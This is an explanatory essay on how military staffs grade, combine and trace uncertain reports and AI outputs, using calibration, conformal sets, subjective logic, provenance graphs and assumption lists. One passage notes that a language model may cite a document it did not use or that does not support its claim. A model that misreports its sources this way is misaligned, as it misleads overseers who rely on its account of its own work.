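NATO forces use an older scheme, the Admiralty Code, which gives each piece of information a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content's credibility. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version in which the letters run from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for an unreliable one, with F for a source that has no history to judge by. A 1 means that other sources confirm the information. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes grades 2 ("probably true") to 5 ("improbable") as decreasing consistency. A 6 means that nobody can judge the information's credibility.

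Staffs could grade software in the same way. *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (2020) applies the code to a decision support system that uses biometric data, on the reasoning that the system's output is only as good as its sources and their information. A newly delivered image model would start at F, meaning only that it has no record in this theatre.

Under NATO's 2003 standard, a rating of 1 requires confirmation from a source other than the existing one. The partner unit's report on the bridge looks like such confirmation, so a hurried officer would raise the bridge's rating to 1, although both units used the same images. The scale also handles corrections poorly. The NATO rules quoted by ETURWG, a working group on uncertainty in information fusion, assign a 5 to information that positively contradicts earlier reports. In the Minab case, an analyst's remark that a military compound had changed would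 contradict the existing entry, so anyone applying the rule literally would have to rate the remark 5, or "improbable".

People also interpret the grades inconsistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which Samet (1975) gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps an enemy was more likely to attack. The captains later put a probability on each grade. In a third of the cases, a captain's two sets of answers conflicted or were inconclusive. Mandel and colleagues (2023) had intelligence analysts judge the same grades twice. Their answers were less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as when others confirm an unreliable source's report. Officers are supposed to judge source and content independently, but older research found that they mostly assign matching pairs such as B2 and C3. To give a probability, someone must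 at least decide how to weigh the source against the content.

### The bridge in numbers

Suppose that the road beyond the bridge is open, so that A2 holds. The battalion gives the bridge a probability of 0.9, and the brigade gives the convoy a 0.8 chance of arriving on time if the bridge holds. The chance of both is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This calculation is sound as far as it goes, but it treats A1 as certain. Imagine that a battalion officer, when pressed, gives A1 a probability of 0.7, and thinks that if the images are older than the flood they reveal nothing, so the bridge is sound with a probability of 0.5. The bridge then holds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is 0.78, and the convoy arrives on time with a probability of

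(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.624

The partner's report pushes the figure the other way if the staff treat it as independent. If they thought the bridge as likely to be sound as not before seeing any report, the prior odds were 1 to 1. A first report that raises the probability to 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine. The partner's report multiplies them by nine again, to 81 to 1, which raises the probability to 81/82, or about 0.99, and the convoy's chance to 0.79. This counts the same evidence twice, because both reports rely on the same images. A third report based on those images would raise the probability that the bridge is sound to 0.999, even though no one had been to the river.

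| What the division assumes | Bridge holds | Convoy on time | ICD 203 term for the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images are recent, one report | 0.90 | 0.72 | Likely |
| The images are recent with a probability of 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.62 | Likely |
| The partner's report is independent | 0.99 | 0.79 | Likely |
| The images are known to be too old | 0.50 | 0.40 | Unlikely |

A division that received only the word "likely" could not distinguish the first three situations, even though it might commit its water reserve at a probability of 0.79 and hold it back at 0.62.

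The partner's report may still have some value, because its analysts looked at the images separately and might have caught a crack that the battalion's model missed. But even if the two together read the images perfectly, the bridge's probability can't exceed 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 while A1 stays at 0.7, because agreement about the images doesn't establish when the aircraft flew. The convoy then has at most a 0.68 chance, lower than the simple product.

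### Combining reports when nobody knows how they are related

The obvious cure for double counting is to find out whether two reports share a source, which is what provenance records are for. When a staff cannot find out, it can use a rule that is safe either way. Julier and Uhlmann (1997), in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*, devised one called covariance intersection for measurements such as positions and speeds. Engineers describe the error of a measurement by its variance, the average squared distance from the truth. With independent measurements that have variances V₁ and V₂, the variance V of the best combination follows from

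1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection replaces this with

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to one, the rule spends a single measurement's worth of evidence, however many reports come in. If neither report understates its own error, the combined one will not either, whatever the hidden relation between them.

Suppose two units locate the same vehicle. One unit's estimate has a variance of 1 east-west and 9 north-south, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, much better overall than either unit alone. The formula for independent reports would give 0.9, which is more precise than the evidence supports if the units share a faulty map. Covariance intersection is more cautious, and when two reports measure the same quantity equally well, it leaves the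 variance unchanged.

Whether a bridge holds is a yes-or-no event, so it needs a related version of the rule that applies the weights to the odds. Two reports at 9 to 1 then combine to 9ʷ × 9¹⁻ʷ, which is still 9 to 1, so the bridge stays at 0.9 and the convoy at 0.72. However, if the partner had flown its own aircraft yesterday, the staff would be discarding a real confirmation. The rule also doesn't help with A1, since it only stops the second report from making a shared mistake look smaller.

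### Whether 0.9 means nine times in ten

This arithmetic depends on the 0.9 being calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten bridges with that rating hold. An auditor can check this by collecting every bridge that the image model rated at about 0.9 and counting how many held. If only seven in ten did, the brigade should read the model's 0.9 as 0.7. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that many image classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities removed much of the problem.

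The Brier score measures the accuracy of a series of forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "held" and 0 for "failed". Lower is better. An officer who gives a bridge a 0.9 probability of holding scores 0.01 if it holds and 0.81 if it doesn't. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. An officer who believes 0.9 can expect an average of 0.09 by saying so, but 0.10 by saying 1 to sound decisive. Few reports in words can be scored this way, and the scoring gives a junior officer a reason to state a doubt.

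But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular kind of case. Suppose that among the bridges rated at 0.9, five in six are concrete and hold 98 per cent of the time, and one in six is masonry and holds half the time. Overall, 90 per cent hold, so the model passes the test, but the rating would badly mislead a division about to send trucks over a masonry bridge. Calibration has to be checked for the kind of case at hand, and an army may have few collapsed masonry bridges to check it on.

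### Language models and stated confidence

A staff can get a probability from a language model by asking for one, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The repeated answers are less independent than they look. Ten answers from one model that has read one undated report share a source, much like assessments from ten partner units that have the same images.

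Training partly explains why these figures are often too high. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence with every answer, using a reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. Calibration improved substantially with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary training for correctness alone made calibration worse.

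Models that reason at length before answering may also be better at judging how likely they are to be right. Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that training for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. These include questions that leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or depend on outdated facts.

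These results are compatible, because a model can be well calibrated on answerable questions and still fail to notice when a question has no answer. The missing date of the bridge images is a problem of this second kind, so a good record on ordinary test questions is weak evidence that a model would notice the date is missing. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and newer ones may well do better.

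SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* (2026) warns that an AI-written assessment may contain the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence" although nobody graded a source or weighed an alternative. A reviewer can ask a human author what the phrase is based on. A probability from a language model is open to the same objection unless somebody has scored that model's earlier probabilities on similar work.

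### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single probability, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, say 90 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure.

An engineer first collects bridges whose condition is known and that the model did not train on, for instance 99 of them. The engineer scores the model's error on each bridge as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer, then ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because 90 is 90 per cent of 100, the number of bridges plus one. Suppose that score is 0.75. For a new bridge, the set includes every answer that scores 0.75 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model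 gives 0.55 to "carries trucks", 0.35 to "carries cars only" and 0.10 to "unsafe", the set contains the first two. The battalion reports that the bridge is open but that it can't rule out a limit to cars, and a planner can act on that.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. A weaker guarantee holds when one command level passes its set to the next. If the brigade uses the battalion's 90 per cent set and adds one of its own, each set misses the truth at most 10 per cent of the time, so both contain it at least 80 per cent of the time, however their errors are related. With three levels, the minimum falls to 70 per cent.

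The 90 per cent figure is guaranteed only if the new bridge is the same kind of case as the 99, in the sense that shuffling it in among them would not change the probabilities. The figure is also an average over all bridges, so it may not hold for masonry bridges, or for bridges that a division picks out because their reports looked good.

### A separate amount for ignorance

A probability of 0.9 may rest on long experience or on very little. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, sets out a calculus that keeps the difference visible. Each opinion consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an amount u for what is not known, and the three add up to 1. If there have been r cases in favour and s against, then

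b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An ordinary probability P is the belief b plus a share of the unknown part u. That share is the base rate a, the probability one would assume without any evidence: P = b + a × u.

Suppose the base rate is 0.5. An engineer who has seen eight bridges like this one, all of which held, has belief b = 0.8, disbelief d = 0 and uncertainty u = 0.2, so P = 0.9. Another engineer who has seen 98, of which 89 held and nine failed, has b = 0.89, d = 0.09 and u = 0.02, so P is also 0.9. The division would get the same probability from both, but the first engineer's higher u means that another look at the bridge could change the answer a good deal.

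The calculus also has a rule for reports passed on by other people. The receiver multiplies b and d by its trust in the sender and moves the rest to u. If the brigade trusts the first engineer's battalion at 0.8, then b falls to 0.64, u rises to 0.36 and P drops to 0.82. Ignorance grows with each handover, which is roughly the opposite of uncertainty absorption. To combine opinions, the user must judge whether the sources are independent and then choose between a rule that adds up the evidence and one that averages it. If the partner unit drew on the same eight bridges, adding would count them twice and raise P to 0.94, while averaging would leave it at 0.9.

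Evidential deep learning, which Preece and Cerutti list among the foundations of their coalition work, trains a neural network to output r and s directly. The network estimates these values without counting cases, though they look like counts. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen et al., 2024) shows that in several such methods, the uncertainty meant to reflect limited data persists even with unlimited training data, when it should disappear. The values may still help flag unusual inputs, but an officer should not read them as a record of experience.

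### When conditions change

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a model's record comes from conditions other than those in which it will be used. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting model trained on one sensor's pictures of a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it another sensor's pictures of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Its confidence was 90 per cent, according to Tucker's report for Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Image models are far better now, but the failure came from a mismatch between training and use, which a better model does not remove.

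War makes such mismatches likely. The ICRC notes in its comments on Holland Michel's study that adversaries may deliberately behave in ways that quickly make training data obsolete. A conformal set then loses its guarantee, because the new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

Supporters of probabilities can reply that the 90 per cent made the failure measurable. If the model had reported only "missile", nobody could have said how overconfident it was. Users can also test the figures on local cases before relying on them, and keep adjusting them afterwards. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that enlarges the prediction sets after each miss and shrinks them slowly after each success, so that over the long run they contain the truth at the intended rate even when conditions drift. The method requires feedback on whether each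 set contained the truth. A logistics unit learns within a day whether its convoy arrived, but a unit that nominates targets may never learn what was in the building, so the reply is much weaker for targeting.

### Assumptions that nobody can put a number on

A3, the assumption that another depot can cover everyone else's needs for twelve hours, depends on decisions that other commanders have not yet made. There is no record of similar cases from which to estimate its probability, and an officer who writes 0.8 may only be recording a feeling. Intelligence services sometimes decline to use probabilities for such questions. In October 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published guidance on assessing an opponent's will to fight. According to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, analysts rate each factor on a five-point verbal scale from "significantly strengthening"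 to "significantly weakening". According to NIU, the DIA experimented in 1976 with percentages for its judgements and letters for its confidence in the sources, but later discontinued the trial.

Where some record exists, a staff can start from it. Jackisch (2026), of the methodology lab at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a way to do this in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*. The analyst begins with the base rate in comparable cases and moves away from it only as far as their confidence warrants. If 60 per cent of depots in past floods covered for a neighbour and a logistics officer estimates 90 per cent with low confidence, the final estimate would stay close to 60. This gives confidence a defined role, which it has lacked under ICD 203. But the result is a single number, so the next headquarters cannot see how much of it was the officer's opinion.

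Without such a record, a range represents the staff's uncertainty more honestly than a single number. In the bridge example, suppose the staff will say only that A1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and that if A1 fails, the bridge is sound with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The convoy's chance then lies between 0.44 and 0.71. If the division wants at least 0.65 before it commits its reserve, the range includes values on both sides of that threshold, and the staff knows that it must find out more.

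A sensitivity test can show the staff what to find out. With the original value of 0.5 for a bridge whose images are too old, the convoy's chance is 0.40 + 0.32 × p, where p is the probability of A1. This reaches 0.65 when p is about 0.78. The staff no longer has to defend a precise figure for A1 and only has to judge whether it is more than about 78 per cent sure that the images came after the flood. If it isn't, a call to the battalion could settle the matter.

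A commander who sends the reserve has acted as if A3 were likely enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a probability. This is a good reason to ask for the break-even value. But the commander may not have a probability in mind that the staff could extract, and a made-up 0.8 can do harm two levels further on, where it looks the same as a measured one.

### When the number replaces the judgement

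The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it leaves that comparison to a commander's judgement in each case. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that AI decision support encourages people to treat the comparison as a calculation. Her main example, which predates current AI systems, is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value that some forces have used. This is a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. She fears that such a figure becomes a standard of what is acceptable, and that commanders will anchor on a machine's first estimate even after new information suggests a different one.

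The cutoff also determines which command level sees the case. Suppose the cutoff is five deaths, and a model estimates four on the assumption that a workshop is empty at night. If families slept there, the estimate would be twelve. With an estimate of four, the case stays at the lower level, and the people who might have questioned the assumption never see it. The estimate for Al Hawijah was also low because of an assumption in the model.

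Dorsey probably goes too far when she writes that deterministic processing leaves no room for uncertainty, because many of these systems produce probabilities, and methods such as subjective logic can express how uncertain those probabilities are. But her point about judgement does not depend on that claim. The ICRC agrees in its comments that technical indicators may inform a decision about whether a person or object is a lawful target, but cannot replace it. It gives the example of a system that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and, in the same output, recommends artillery. The 85 per cent applies only to the identification of the vehicle, but a tired reader could easily take it as confidence that firing is wise or lawful.

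*Judgment Under tempo*, a 2026 essay by Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. The evidence on how staff respond to the uncertainty shown on their screens is mixed.

Those who favour probabilities can accept most of this and use numbers only for questions of fact, such as whether the workshop is empty. They can also apply the cutoff to the top of the range, which is twelve deaths in the example. The case would then go to the higher level because the estimate depended on an unconfirmed assumption. An officer there would still have to decide whether four deaths, or twelve, would be excessive for the sake of one workshop, and explain why in words.

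## The case for recording where every input came from

In the bridge example, the division's estimate depended on whether the partner unit had used the battalion's images or its own. Officers can disagree about the right probability for a bridge, but which images each unit used is a fact that software can record at the time. With a provenance record, which also covers the processes and people behind an output, the division could look up whether the two reports share a source.

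Keeping such a record doesn't require understanding how the model works. Someone can record that a neural network rated the bridge at 0.9 at 14:10 on Tuesday, from a particular set of images, without knowing why it gave that rating. The same kind of record works for a neural network, a spreadsheet and a lieutenant working by hand, and a chain of command may well contain all three. An investigator who was not there can check the record against the files instead of relying on people's memories. The inquiry into the Belgrade bombing had to rely on memories of two telephone calls.

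Recording where every input came from also saves the battalion from guessing which of its assumptions the division will need, as long as the battalion's report links to its sources. The division can follow the link when it is about to commit its water reserve and ignore it the rest of the time.

### Entities, activities and agents

Headquarters can join their records only if they all use the same format. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a widely used one. It describes everything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a report or a building. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

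The standard also names the relations between them. "Used" links an activity to an entity it drew on, and "was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it. "Was derived from" links a new entity to an older one that influenced it. Other relations link activities and entities to the agents responsible for them, and link an agent to another agent on whose behalf it acted. If a sergeant runs the image model for the battalion's intelligence officer, the record can name both, and under W3C's definition the officer keeps some responsibility for the result.

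The phrase "fixed aspects" in the standard allows a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge to be two different entities. The bridge before the flood and the bridge after it can also be two entities. If the aircraft flew before the flood, its images show the first, while the battalion's report concerns the second. Assumption A1 is that the images and the report concern the same entity.

A set of provenance records can also be an entity, with its own author and date. The division can then find out who compiled the battalion's record, and whether they did so on the day or after the bridge collapsed.

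### The bridge example as a graph

Each row below is an activity. Together the rows form a graph, because what one activity generates, another uses.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance flight | | Aerial images | Aircrew |
| Battalion's assessment | Aerial images | Battalion's bridge report (0.9) | Image model, battalion officer |
| Partner's assessment | Aerial images | Partner's bridge report | Partner unit's analysts |
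| Convoy planning | Battalion's bridge report | Convoy plan | Brigade planner |
| Planning for the water reserve | Convoy plan, partner's bridge report, depot stock figures | Recommendation to commit the reserve | Division's AI system, logistics officer |

If the division commander asks what the recommendation is based on, the software finds the activity that generated it, lists what that activity used, and repeats this for every item until it reaches items with no recorded origin. It traces the recommendation to the convoy plan, the partner's report and the stock figures, then the plan to the battalion's report, and both bridge reports to the images and the time of the flight. Anyone who knows when the river rose can compare that with the time of the flight and see the problem with A1.

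A forward query traces everything derived from an input. If the aircrew's logbook shows that they flew before the flood, the software starts at the images, finds every activity that used them, lists what those activities generated, and repeats the search for each result. It reaches both bridge reports, the convoy plan and the recommendation. It also finds the agents responsible for each, which gives a list of people to warn, including some at division who have never heard of the images. The documents need rechecking but may still be right, since the bridge may have survived.

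To find out whether the two bridge reports are independent, the software traces each of them back and compares the results:

origins of the battalion's report ∩ origins of the partner's report = {aerial images, reconnaissance flight}

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". Because the result is not empty, the staff should not treat the second report as separate confirmation. A similar query could have exposed the circular coordinate check before the Belgrade bombing, if the database entry had carried a link to its origin. An officer still has to judge whether the shared item could make both reports wrong, because nearly any two military reports share something if traced back far enough, even if it is only a base map. An empty result may mean only that somebody failed to keep a record.

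### Allied IMPACT: from messages to a story

Allied IMPACT, a military prototype built by an international team, has used the W3C model in a working control system. It lets one operator supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles of different kinds, a job that has traditionally needed a team for each vehicle. *But Why?*, by Wark, Nowina-Krowicki, Lucero and Lange of Australian and American defence laboratories, describes the prototype's provenance component. The paper appears in the proceedings of an OZCHI workshop in Melbourne, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018). The problem it addresses resembles the division's, because one changed piece of information could alter the picture on the operator's screen, the limits on what the vehicles could do and the options on offer, and the operator could not easily tell why.

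The system's parts exchange messages through a central hub. The provenance component monitors these messages and records what happens in the W3C's provenance terms. Reports, assessments and tasks are entities, actions and events are activities, and software components, vehicles and people are agents. Because it works from the messages, the component can record the dependencies between AI tools without information about how any of them produces its output.

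A second module turns the graph into a story. It starts from one item, such as a vehicle's task, follows the links from it, and arranges what it finds as a tree. The tree follows Rhetorical Structure Theory, an account of how the parts of a text relate to each other. The root is the central message, and the branches are supporting statements of five types: preparation, background, elaboration, continuation and conclusion. The types also determine the order of the story. Statements further from the root add more detail, so the module can shorten the story by cutting outer branches without making it incoherent. How much it cuts depends on what the operator probably needs to know, how they have used the system before, and how busy they are.

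In the demonstration, someone updated an intelligence report. The system traced the update forward to an air vehicle whose task now needed reassessing, and notified the operator. It then explained the reassessment by following the links back from the task. An animated human figure narrated the events while a table showed their order and a map showed the places involved.

Wark and colleagues demonstrate the system but report no trial with users, so their paper provides no evidence that the stories help anyone decide. The team later took Allied IMPACT to Autonomous Warrior, an exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia in November 2018. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports six live trials, in which seven military experts watched an experienced operator, and seven simulated trials, in which the experts operated the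 system themselves. The operators completed more than 92 per cent of their missions on average. Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept, though the experts' trust in the system varied. But these results concern the whole system, with its 22 components, and none isolates the effect of the provenance stories.

*Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust*, by Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues, adds that the team deliberately chose a simple case for the exercise, small enough to avoid problems of scale. The team then built an interactive timeline for larger graphs, but the paper calls this work preliminary and reports no user evaluation of it either.

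### What to store for a language model

If the division's AI system is a language model, reconstructing what happened requires more than a list of the files it opened. The record needs at least the following.

| What to store | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system, since a provider may change the model behind an unchanged name |
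| The full prompt, including standing instructions that the user never sees | Whether the staff asked for the fastest plan or the safest |
| Retrieved documents, in the version retrieved | Whether the model had the flood warning in front of it |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Which depot the model looked up, and how much water it had at that hour |
| The draft, the human edits and the approval | Whether an officer deleted a caveat, and who accepted the result |

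People tend to overlook the last row because engineers usually design logs for debugging software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same log as technical events, each with the name of the person who decided, the reasons and any conditions. In its hypothetical hospital case, a language model drafts notes after patients' visits, and follow-up on abnormal test results becomes less reliable. The investigators need to know which version and templates were in use and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. A division would need the same figure to find out whether its staff still read the recommendations they approve.

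Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the shared log may contain only fingerprints and short summaries of prompts and answers, with pointers to fuller records under stricter control, to protect privacy and save space. An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed a prompt, but can't recover the prompt from it, so if the fuller record disappears, the auditor can no longer find out what the staff asked.

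*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C model to AI agents (systems that carry out several steps by themselves), so that their prompts and responses can belong to the same graph as the reports they draw on. The graph improves on a chronological log, which, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, may show that a tool returned a result and that the agent later acted, without showing whether the result affected the action. That survey of 71 works proposes further relations that the W3C standard lacks, including "support" and "contradict". The analyst's 2019 remarks about the Minab site lacked a "contradict" link, though somebody would have had to create it, because it depends on comparing what two texts mean.

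Wang and colleagues therefore want every link labeled with how it came about. The software may have recorded it at the time, a person or another model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it, for example by citing a document. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that it did not use or that does not support the claim. If the division's AI system cites the partner's report to justify trusting the bridge, this shows only that the system produced the citation.

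### Making changes to the record visible

After a disaster, the people who hold the log may be the people it would embarrass. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text changes. Ojewale and colleagues calculate each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

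fingerprint of entry 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint of entry 2)

If somebody alters the image date in entry 2 after the bridge has collapsed, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint too, entry 3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor finds the first mismatch by recalculating the chain.

Ojewale and colleagues write that this check confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That claim is too strong for a simple chain, because anyone with full control of the log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where the log's owner can't reach it guards against this, and the paper recommends signatures and outside timestamping services for more demanding uses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026)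 takes a similar approach for AI agents and, as its full title indicates, anchors its audit trail on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold jointly. An army can do this more simply by having the battalion send its latest fingerprint to the brigade with every report, so that the brigade holds a copy the battalion cannot change.

Few existing tools seem to have such protection. Without it, a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. Wang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed, though their search followed citations from 15 starting works and may have missed some. Tamper-evidence also doesn't make an entry true, since the chain will preserve the wrong date for the flight if a clerk types it in.

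### What a log of inputs leaves out

The most serious objection is that a log records the inputs people and systems used, but an assumption often stands in for an input they did not use. The brigade planner assumed the road beyond the bridge was open (A2) without consulting a road report. The graph therefore has no entry for the road, and a backward query will not reveal the gap.

Advocates can reply that software can search for a missing input if a rule specifies which inputs to expect. Ojewale and colleagues propose profiles for particular sectors, which might, for example, require an approval in the log before any deployment. An army could require every convoy plan to use a road report less than a day old, and the software would then have flagged the brigade's plan. This works well for assumptions that the rule writers foresaw, but it would not have revealed that the damage model made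 no allowance for secondary explosions at Al Hawijah. A log could still have shown which model produced the estimate, and who accepted it for a target they knew to be a bomb factory.

A log can also include too much, because a system can use an input without its recommendation depending on it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the division's AI system may have opened the partner's report and ignored it. To find out, someone has to run the system again without the report and see whether the recommendation changes. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one comparison proves little. If the system recommended committing the reserve in 18 of 20 runs with the report and in 9 of 20 without it, the report evidently mattered. Wang and colleagues advise organisations to spend money on being able to do such reruns rather than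 on more detailed logs, because even a very detailed log can't show what would have happened otherwise. But a rerun requires the same model, documents and tool results, and after a year the provider may have withdrawn the model.

### Where the links break

Allied IMPACT could record so much because its messages passed through one hub. A division and its battalions use several networks, and some important information travels by telephone. If an officer reads the battalion's report over the radio and a clerk types it into another system, the new entry has no link to the original report. Secrecy causes further gaps in the record, because the division may not be allowed to tell a partner where a report came from.

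Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for organisations that can't share their logs. The sender provides a reference to the log entry, fingerprints of the relevant files and a few harmless facts, and the receiver can check that the entry exists and is unchanged without reading it. In the bridge example, the battalion could send the time of the flight and a fingerprint of the images. In a common format, the fingerprint is only 64 characters, short enough to send over a poor radio link. If the partner's report carried the same fingerprint, the division would know that both units had used the same images, even if it wasn't allowed to see them.

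This works only with exact copies, because cropping an image changes its fingerprint. Giving each set of images a fixed identifier when the aircraft lands, and keeping it on every copy, would be safer. Ojewale and colleagues designed their pointers for companies with trade secrets, and classified networks are a harder case. A matching identifier might reveal that two allies depend on the same secret source, and an intelligence service could reasonably refuse to send one. The report should then at least be marked "origin withheld", so that the division does not count it as independent.

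### When there is too much to read

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that continuous use of a language model can generate millions of records. Shortening those records for a busy reader brings back the original problem. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a shortened story from Allied IMPACT may keep the key points but lose details that would have helped the operator judge how far to trust the result. The date of the images could easily be one of those details.

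People should search these records instead of reading them. A forward query takes the same few steps whether the log has a thousand entries or ten million, and the user sees only the documents it reaches. Cunningham and colleagues' timeline opens with a short version, and users can click on an event to see the systems behind it and then the messages, although they have to suspect that these details matter. Queries can also return too much. If a base map proves wrong, the results may include every plan in the division. The staff could start with plans not yet carried out, but someone would still have to judge which of them the error affects.

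In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents for the Brazilian armed forces that would deliver each recommendation with its supporting evidence. They have not built a prototype, but they would test one in a simulated exercise, partly by measuring the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain back to their sources. That would be a useful check for broken links, but a recommendation would pass even if nobody on the staff opened the chain.

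## The case for listing assumptions and what depends on them

The provenance record in the bridge example has no entry for the road beyond the river, because the brigade planner never looked at a road report. A list of assumptions would include the road if the planner noticed and wrote down the assumption that it was open (A2). Supporters of such lists argue that before a division commits its only water reserve, it most needs to learn from the levels below which assumptions would overturn the recommendation if false and whom to call about each one, and that it can do without most other information.

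A unit can also share a written assumption with people who aren't allowed to see the evidence behind it. For example, the battalion can tell an ally that its report assumes the aircraft flew after the last flood, even if the ally isn't allowed to see the images.

### What staffs and analysts already do

Under US Army planning doctrine, a staff should separate facts from assumptions when it analyses a mission. It should accept an assumption only if the assumption is likely to be true and planning can't continue without it, and should then try to replace it with a fact. A2 would pass both tests on a night when nobody can reach the far bank. A planner following the doctrine would write A2 down and ask for a patrol or a drone to look at the road.

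Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their judgement, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. An American training manual illustrates the check with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. The police were looking for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two people, neither of them white, in a dark blue car.

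Both exercises mainly improve the work of the people who do them. The list of assumptions can easily stay in the office where it was written while the conclusion goes up to the next headquarters.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed a fuller method for the US Army around 1990. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions behind a plan, work out which could fail within the period the plan covers, and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption weakening. They then define shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

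*Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. By this definition, the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important to the Army's concept for future operations. The assumption that the Army would have allies was not, because the concept would have worked without them, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to fight alongside other nations. Dewar's later book of the same title calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

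Under this definition, an assertion can be an assumption whether or not it is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" counts as an assumption under the method, even though it sounds like a fact, because someone arrived at the number indirectly. The coordinates of the supposed Yugoslav headquarters in Belgrade would have counted as an assumption too.

A plan's explicit assumptions are those that a higher headquarters ordered the staff to make or that the staff chose. Plans also contain implicit assumptions, which nobody noticed or nobody wanted to raise. One Army document implicitly assumed that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which its writers were unlikely to question. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to look for implicit assumptions by interviewing the plan's writers and finding sentences that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals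 something about the world the writers expect, but "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals very little, since no army would aim for the opposite.

They tried this on the Army's concept for future operations and agreed with its writers on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They print nine examples and concede that only the implicit ones among them were arguably important. The sample is small and the team was judging its own work, but the result suggests that the assumptions a staff can list most easily may be the least worth sending.

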